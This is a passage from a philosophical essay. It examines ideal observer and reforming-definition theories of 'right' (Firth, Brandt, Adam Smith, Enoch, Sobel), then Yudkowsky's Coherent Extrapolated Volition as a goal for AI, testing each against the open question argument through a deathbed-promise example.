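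Brandt considers several answers. That the other preference is better can't be a new empirical fact that would change the man's mind, since he has already taken in all the empirical facts. Perhaps it is a nonnatural fact, which no science could discover, but Brandt ignores this possibility because it isn't clear what such a fact would be. Perhaps it is a tautology that following the better preference is better, but then we can ask why the man should care about what is better. The words "is the best thing" may also influence him because he has learned to respond to them, but Brandt thinks it would be absurd for the man to let words guide his conduct in place of facts.

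This is a good argument against Firth. If "better" refers to an ideal observer's preferences, the man already knows those preferences and is unmoved by them. Brandt is asking the question of authority, and he thinks it has no good answer when the person's own informed preference conflicts with the observer's.

The argument is much weaker against Moore, who thought goodness was a nonnatural property and would have objected to Brandt setting such properties aside in one sentence. The argument also assumes that a fact can give the man a reason to change his preference only if knowing that fact would tend to change the preference. Someone who thinks people can fully understand a good reason and remain unmoved will reject that assumption.

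The concert is also a favourable case for Brandt, because it is hard to think of a better authority on what a man should listen to than his own informed taste. Brandt says that much the same holds for moral obligation, but there he needs the "normal degree" of concern for others, which knowledge of the facts may not produce. A callous man could have every fact about the hospital's patients vividly in mind and still not care about them. If someone tells him which rules he would support if he cared more, he can ask why that matters, just as the concertgoer asked about "better".

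### Reforming definitions

Brandt developed the proposal in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). Rosati (2005), in *Brandt, R. B. (1910–1997)*, calls Brandt's method one of "reforming definitions", which replace vague ethical words with terms clear enough for evidence to bear on the traditional questions. "Rational" applies to desires, actions and moral systems that would survive as much criticism by facts and logic as possible. "Good" means rationally desired. Brandt tests desires by imagining a process he calls cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person repeatedly brings all the available relevant information to mind, as vividly as possible and at the right moments. A desire is rational if it would survive this process or the process would produce it. "Right" and "wrong" depend on the moral code that all fully rational people would tend to support for a society in which they expected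 to spend their lives.

The woman's question about the savings therefore becomes whether fully rational people would support a code that let someone break a deathbed promise when the money could do more good elsewhere. Brandt thought they would choose a code that broadly maximizes welfare, and that its rules would have to be few and simple enough for people to learn. Rosati reports his argument that a code permitting secret murders would not maximize welfare, and one could argue something similar about secretly broken promises. If everyone knew the code allowed them, the dying would have less reason to trust anyone with their savings. So the code might require her to give the money to the yacht club, even if Firth's observers, judging this one act, would favour the hospital.

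The argument about trust depends on people knowing what the code permits. McDonald notices that Brandt sometimes seems to say that rules don't count as moral rules unless people can publicly know and advocate them. McDonald points out that this would be an argument from the meaning of "moral", a kind of argument that Brandt's deepest convictions about how to do moral philosophy rule out.

A reforming definition doesn't report what anyone means, so a person's sense that her question is still open doesn't refute it. Critics have objected instead that Brandt closes questions we need to be able to ask. Rosati gives the example of a man whose desire to smoke survives cognitive psychotherapy. He has repeatedly pictured the diseased lungs and the early funeral, and he still wants a cigarette. By Brandt's definition his desire is rational, yet it seems sensible to ask whether it is rational for him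 to smoke.

In the 1963 lecture Brandt said that this sort of question makes no sense, "at least in my sense of 'rational'". That qualification makes the claim trivially true, since any definition settles whether something that meets it counts as the thing defined. In the ordinary sense of "rational", the smoker's question is still open in just the way Moore described. Brandt has a better defense than stipulation, which is that the smoker has taken in every relevant fact and made no mistake in logic, so anyone who still calls him irrational ought to be able to say what he has missed. A critic might reply that the smoker has missed nothing but gives his health too little weight. Brandt can accept this criticism only if more facts or better logic would change that weight.

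He left it out because he thought that, if the moral philosopher's job is to bring facts and logic to bear on choice as fully as possible, a definition in terms of facts and logic is the right one. That view of the job is open to doubt. Adrian Piper makes a related complaint in *Brandt's Instrumentalism*. Brandt adopts an instrumental conception of rationality, on which reason serves ends that it doesn't set, and then justifies that conception by its usefulness. A critic who rejects the conception can also reject the justification. Piper also argues that the agent chooses Brandt's code more because of her independent benevolence than because of cognitive psychotherapy. This brings back the difficulty about the callous man. If benevolence has to come from outside the account of rationality, we can't tell someone who lacks it that facts and logic alone require him to support the code.

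### "But is it my duty?"

Suppose the woman concludes that, with every fact vividly in mind, she would choose to send the money to the hospital. She then asks whether it is her duty to keep her word. Brandt grants that people can believe a choice is rational and still wonder whether it is their duty not to make it. He could take her to be asking which rules she would want in people's consciences if she were rational and normally concerned for others, so he wouldn't have to say she had changed the subject. He admits that those rules may forbid the choice that is rational for her, and he calls such conflicts an important problem for moral philosophy.

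But once she has both answers she still has to decide what to do. If there is no further question whether it is reasonable to make the choice she would make when fully informed, then her informed preference seems to override the rule whenever the two conflict. People ordinarily take a duty to count against even their well-informed preferences. Brandt could reply that his replacement loses nothing, since people have always been able to ask whether it is reasonable to do their duty. But many of them have concluded that it is, even when doing it leaves them worse off, and his definition of "rational" rules out that answer whenever their informed preferences conflict with their duty.

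Towards the end of the lecture, Brandt concedes that ordinary language is still a test of any new set of concepts. If we had grown used to the new concepts and still wanted to ask the old questions in their old sense, we would have reason to think the new concepts were flawed and needed changing. This test is fairer than Moore's, because almost any definition of "right" sounds odd at first, and the oddness may wear off. No society has adopted Brandt's definitions, so we don't know whether they would pass it. Philosophers who have studied the definitions closely still want to ask about the smoker, which is weak evidence against them.

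Even if people stopped asking the old questions, that wouldn't prove the new concepts adequate, as another of Brandt's examples shows. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that the only moral term in the Navajo language is a word meaning roughly "dangerous" or "imprudent". Its speakers would have no way to ask whether an act benefits the whole group. They might never feel the lack, but Brandt's response is "So much the worse for them!"

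Campbell would replace more of our moral vocabulary than Brandt did. He proposes that we stop speaking of right, wrong and duty and speak only of what is morally better or worse. People who grew up speaking only this way might agree that sending the money to the hospital was better and never think to ask whether the woman had a duty to keep her promise. By Brandt's own reasoning about the Navajo, that question could still be worth asking.

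## Coherent extrapolated volition and the authority of idealized wishes

Brandt gave up on the ordinary meaning of "right", but anyone who appeals to a hypothetical judge still has to explain why people should care how that judge would react. In *Moral Agent and Impartial Spectator*, Harman (1986) withdrew a related objection he had made in a textbook nine years earlier. He had complained that a person who acts to win a spectator's approval is too "outer directed" to be acting morally. Someone who keeps a promise should be thinking about the promise, not about how keeping it would look. Harman later found that Adam Smith had considered this objection and had a plausible reply.

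### Why care what a spectator would approve?

Harman thinks that a spectator theory has to explain why an agent should care how spectators react and why spectators should care what the agent does. The second question leads to the puzzle from Plato's *Euthyphro* of whether acts are right because spectators favour them or spectators favour them because they are right. Since Firth makes rightness depend on the observers' favour, observers who favoured an act for being right would be favouring it because they favoured it, so they need some other reason.

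Smith's predecessors had answers to both questions. Francis Hutcheson thought benevolence moves agents to act well and spectators to approve. Harman replies that general benevolence is usually feeble, whereas people's aversion to lying or breaking promises can be as strong as self-interest. Hume explained promise-keeping largely by self-interest, since nobody will cooperate with a person who can't be trusted. Self-interest is strong enough, but Harman thinks it is aimed at the wrong thing. It also gives the woman with her dead friend's savings little reason to keep her word, because nobody else knows she gave it.

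According to Smith, a spectator imagines being in the agent's place, and approves if the agent's reaction matches the one the spectator imagines having. Agents want this sympathy. A child learns to restrain its outbursts to get it, by picturing itself as others see it. Eventually this becomes a habit, and the child judges its own conduct impartially even when nobody is watching. By then it has partly become an impartial spectator, so it cares about what such a spectator cares about rather than about winning praise.

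This is a good answer to the charge of outer-directedness. If the woman grew up as Smith describes, she can consider the matter impartially and find that she herself cares about the patients, or about the promise. But Smith has explained how people come to care, and she could accept his explanation and still ask whether to go on caring. On Harman's reading, convention strongly influences Smith's spectators, because people learn from ordinary behavior what others will sympathize with. If everyone around her had treated deathbed promises as mere sentiment, her inner spectator would probably do so too. Firth's observer is less likely to inherit local customs, but growing up doesn't make anyone omniscient, so Smith's story doesn't explain why she should care about Firth's observer. Harman was unsure whether to prefer Smith's theory to one that starts from the agent's own principles.

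### Why improve the conditions?

In "Why Idealize?" (2005), David Enoch raised a difficulty for anyone who gives Firth's answer to the *Euthyphro* question. It makes sense to ask someone with a good watch for the time because the time doesn't depend on anyone's reading and a good watch tracks it. Requiring a judge to be calm, informed and impartial would make sense in the same way if these traits helped the judge detect which acts were right. But on Firth's theory there is no prior rightness to detect, so its defenders need another reason to count a calm observer's approval and not an angry one's. They could reply that angry observers would give the wrong verdicts. This only shows that the theory needs the improved conditions to get plausible results, and doesn't explain why a theory that bases rightness on responses should have them.

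Firth drew his conditions from the way we settle moral questions. The difficulty remains because people who check the facts and wait until they are calm usually think there is a right answer to find.

David Sobel replied in 2009 that theories basing value on our attitudes have their own reason to idealize. In Bernard Williams's example, a man wants to drink what is in his glass because he thinks it is gin, but it is petrol. His desire is poor evidence of his attitude to drinking petrol. If we correct his belief, we learn how he responds to the drink as it really is, and we don't have to assume that drinks have a value independent of anyone's response.

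Enoch answered in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. He starts from the fact that philosophers who base normative truths on our responses rarely let all our actual responses count. Sobel's reason for privileging some responses seems to justify requiring an observer to be informed, and perhaps to imagine vividly, but not to be disinterested. For example, a mother may know exactly what a prize is and who the other children are, and still want her own child to win it.

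### Idealized wishes as a goal for AI

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed making idealized wishes the initial goal of an artificial intelligence powerful enough to reshape the world. If such a system's goals differed from ours, we might be unable to stop it. Muehlhauser and Helm say that programming it to pursue what we want, before it outgrows our control, may be the only lasting solution. But people's current wants often rest on mistakes. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, so giving him box A would not help him much.

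Yudkowsky therefore proposed that the AI should act on humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV. Roughly, this is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had developed further together. It counts only to the extent that their wishes would then agree, and the extrapolation should follow the method people would want.

The diamond case fits Sobel's reason for idealizing, but another of Yudkowsky's cases does not. Fred has decided to kill Steve, supposedly to protect other people but really because he hates Steve. He also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky wouldn't count the killing as part of Fred's volition, because a Fred with less hatred would be horrified by it. Here the extrapolation corrects a false belief, but it also gives one of Fred's desires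 priority over another because Fred wishes he didn't have the hatred.

CEV and Firth's theory both appeal to improved responses, but the responses belong to different beings. Firth appeals to any possible ideal observer. Yudkowsky starts from existing people, about six billion when he wrote, and a different population might have a different CEV. In his proposal, whether to include other beings later, such as chimpanzees, depends on the extrapolated wishes of those people.

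Firth also requires each observer to be disinterested. Yudkowsky wants the procedure to be fair, in that programmers get no larger say than anyone else, but he doesn't require the wishes that go into it to be impartial. He considers a case in which only 20% of people would care about fairness. The other 80% might let anyone with enough computing power create innocent conscious beings and torture them, or might exclude the 20% from the process. Yudkowsky calls this a real possibility, but he refuses to add a rule against it, because he sees no point in a procedure that its designers adjust until it gives the results they wanted. Harrison's complaint about rigging the election therefore has less force here than it had against Firth, but it still has some, because Yudkowsky would let the programmers abandon a bad result and start again with, say, an idealized human given an initial push towards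 altruism. He suggests allowing them about three tries.

The two proposals also treat disagreement differently. On Firth's definition, an act is neither right nor wrong if ideal observers would disagree about it. Yudkowsky wants the AI to leave options open where people's future wishes are unpredictable, and to shut down safely if humanity's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate. He treats agreement as a matter of degree, so a strong, settled preference held by 10% of people might counter a weak and confused one held by 60%. He also thinks it should take less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. But before finishing the essay, he came to doubt that these rules belonged in the AI's starting instructions, because they might make it too hard for humanity to replace a flawed procedure with a better one.

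The most important difference for the open question objection is that Firth defines a word, while Yudkowsky specifies a goal. CEV isn't even a reforming definition like Brandt's, since Yudkowsky doesn't ask anyone to use "right" in a new way.

### "Humanity would want it, but should it be done?"

Suppose that extrapolated humanity, rather than ideal observers, favours giving the savings to the hospital. The woman knows this and asks whether it is right to give them. Firth's observers imagined what the promise meant to her friend, but he is dead and CEV starts from the living, so his wishes matter only to the extent that living people would care about promises to the dead. Her own extrapolated wish is one among billions and may be outweighed.

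Yudkowsky probably wouldn't want an AI to instruct her. He hoped that it would settle on a small set of background rules for the world and not manage individual lives, and he guessed that an AI that argued with humanity would harm people. The question is more pressing for whoever builds the system. If extrapolated humanity would want the AI to redirect money from yacht clubs to hospitals regardless of any promises, should the AI do it?

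The objection from meaning can't show that CEV is a mistake. The programmers can agree that "right" doesn't mean "what extrapolated humanity would want" and build the system anyway, just as a town can decide a dispute by referendum without thinking that "just" means "approved by most voters". But the town can still ask whether the result was just, and the programmers can ask the same about the AI's goal.

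Yudkowsky writes that a coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) "has no moral authority", and that he would not be obliged to change his opinions if it conflicted with them. He would decline to help people get some things even if their extrapolated wishes agreed on them. He also considers appointing a "Last Judge", a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome before the AI acted and could only approve or reject it. The Last Judge would know what extrapolated humanity wanted and would still have to decide whether it should happen, which is the open question.

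The Last Judge's job would be hard to do well. Yudkowsky points out that an American of 1800, shown the America of 2000, would have been horrified by some of its moral improvements. Even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. The Last Judge's horror might mean that the extrapolation had gone wrong, or that the Last Judge's own moral views were outdated.

### Why defer to extrapolated wishes?

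CEV's best defence is that we don't know which moral views are correct. Yudkowsky ridicules plans to give an AI a short list of great moral principles, because nobody who makes such a plan asks what happens if the principles are wrong. People once thought slavery normal and harmless, and something we do now may be just as bad. CEV gives us a chance to discover such a mistake before a machine makes it permanent. If some moral argument would convince everyone who heard it with an open mind, Yudkowsky expects the extrapolation to find it, although he doubts that such an argument exists.

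This defence answers Enoch well, because if extrapolation is a way of finding out what is right, knowledge and reflection matter for the same reason that a good watch does. But extrapolated humanity can then be wrong, just as a watch can. Anyone who defends CEV in this way has to accept that the open question makes sense and give some reason to expect that people who knew more and thought longer would get closer to the truth.

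People's wishes might not become more alike when idealized. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, criticize the idea, which they associate with Yudkowsky, that disagreements are misunderstandings about an objective everyone's better self would endorse. They think argument can't remove all conflict, and that societies hold together because they have ways of handling it. *Positive Alignment* (2026), which proposes directing AI towards human flourishing, also declines to assume that flourishing can be extrapolated to a coherent endpoint. Yudkowsky did allow for failures of agreement, but an AI that shuts down in such cases can't tell people what to do about their disagreement.

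CEV may also be the least arbitrary choice. Yudkowsky asks what advice we would give to al-Qaeda programmers who were building a powerful AI and sincerely wanted to avoid a terrible mistake. Neither side could persuade the other to adopt its values, but each could advise the other to distrust its present opinions, to ask what it would think if it knew more, and to include everyone. Yudkowsky thinks he should follow the advice he would give them.

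This argument appeals to people who already accept that they should treat their own convictions as they treat their opponents'. Someone certain that God has revealed the truth to only one side has no reason to accept it. Yudkowsky admits that handing the decision to humanity is itself a decision, and the programmers must also choose how the extrapolation begins. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) points out that the usual conditions for idealizing someone's preferences, such as full information and time to reflect, express preferences about how to form preferences. Some people, for example, feel that what they truly want emerges at emotional moments. *The Specification Trap* (2025) raises the same problem for rules about how to resolve conflicts between values, because people disagree about those rules too.

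Yudkowsky's remedy is to let the extrapolated wishes revise the procedure. He sees that the revision needs a starting point, and that different starting points might lead to different procedures, each the best by its own standard. He says he could accept any of them that produced a good place to live. This is sensible, but it relies on a judgement about what makes a place good to live in. If the wishes a procedure produces favour that procedure, that is only weak support for it, since a cult can also teach its recruits to be grateful for their training.

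The most ambitious defence is that there is nothing else for "should" to mean. Yudkowsky imagines someone who objects that certain rights hold regardless of what anyone thinks. He replies that an AI can look for these rights only in people, because the conviction that a right is inalienable exists in human minds and, as far as an AI can tell, is recorded nowhere else. CEV extrapolates that conviction along with everything else people think about morality. Yudkowsky says that all he can do with his own moral questions is take the answer he would give if he knew more and had grown up further with everyone else, and "call it the right answer".

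The fact that an AI has to learn about morality from us doesn't show that morality is about us. Mathematicians' beliefs about prime numbers are also in human minds, but they aren't beliefs about what mathematicians would think after further reflection. Yudkowsky also can't easily extend this defence from his own extrapolated answer to humanity's, because he insists that the two may differ. If he calls his own answer right and the majority's extrapolated wishes conflict with it, by his own usage the majority wants something wrong. He comes close to saying this when he writes that if libertarianism is correct, he is wrong to design a system that allows coercion. He doesn't add that this depends on how the majority's wishes turn out.

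In *Position*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) object that CEV is "volitional all the way down", because its criterion of correctness is still what humanity would want. They propose that an AI should aim at competence, within constraints of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness that no one's preferences can override. They think each of these has an external benchmark. For example, reality determines whether a statement is accurate, however many people would prefer it to be false. On their view, an AI couldn't tell the yacht club that there had never been a promise, even if extrapolated humanity would approve of the lie.

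Kazeev and Phan's constraints would rule out some bad outcomes that CEV permits, but they don't close the open question. People can still ask whether anyone should carry out a competent, honest and lawful plan. An external benchmark for honesty can show whether an AI has been honest, but not why honesty should come before everything else. Kazeev and Phan say these standards should take priority because they express what people aspire to when they reflect on the AI they would actually want. This is also an appeal to what people want on reflection, although Kazeev and Phan would not let further reflection overturn the standards.

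### When "ought" doesn't settle it

A moral realist, who believes that moral truths don't depend on anyone's wishes, might conclude that CEV is the wrong guide to what we should do. If we knew the moral truth, the realist thinks, we wouldn't need to ask what humanity would want. Clarke-Doane's "new open question" challenges the assumption that knowing the moral truth would settle what to do.

Clarke-Doane adapts Moral Twin Earth, the planet whose people use moral words as we do but refer to different properties. Suppose we know that we ought to kill one person to save five, but that we also "ought-twin" not to kill the one, where "ought-twin" is Clarke-Doane's name for another property. A visitor to the other planet could know both facts and still wonder which to act on. Replying that we ought to do what we ought to do doesn't help, because we also ought-twin to do what we ought-twin to do.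 Clarke-Doane adds that the problem remains even if "ought" means "ought, all things considered".

A realist could answer that "ought" picks out a more natural property than "ought-twin" does, meaning one that marks a deeper division in the world. Clarke-Doane replies with an example from Matti Eklund. Two communities use "tasty" for different foods, and one community's word happens to pick out foods that share a chemical element. Nobody would conclude that this community has better taste. If "natural" is instead a normative word, it will have a twin of its own, and we can ask again which of the two to use.

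Many people will feel that someone who grants that she ought, all things considered, to keep her promise has no question left about what to do, though she may have trouble doing it. Clarke-Doane insists that a question does remain, and that it is about deliberation, not motivation. If he is right, it arises for every view on which moral judgements state facts, including realism. The open question then gives realists no special advantage over CEV, since we could know the moral facts and still wonder what to do, just as we could with facts about extrapolated wishes. CEV still has an additional gap, because the woman can know what extrapolated humanity would want without knowing what she ought to do, whereas if she knew the realist's moral facts, she would at least know that.

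Clarke-Doane thinks that only some non-cognitivists escape, namely those who treat the question of what one ought to do as the question of what to do. On their view, we settle it by forming an intention, not by learning another fact. Yudkowsky's position is similar. He doesn't expect to find a grand unifying theory of morality because, he writes, we will have to find the answer the hard way, "by making the decision".
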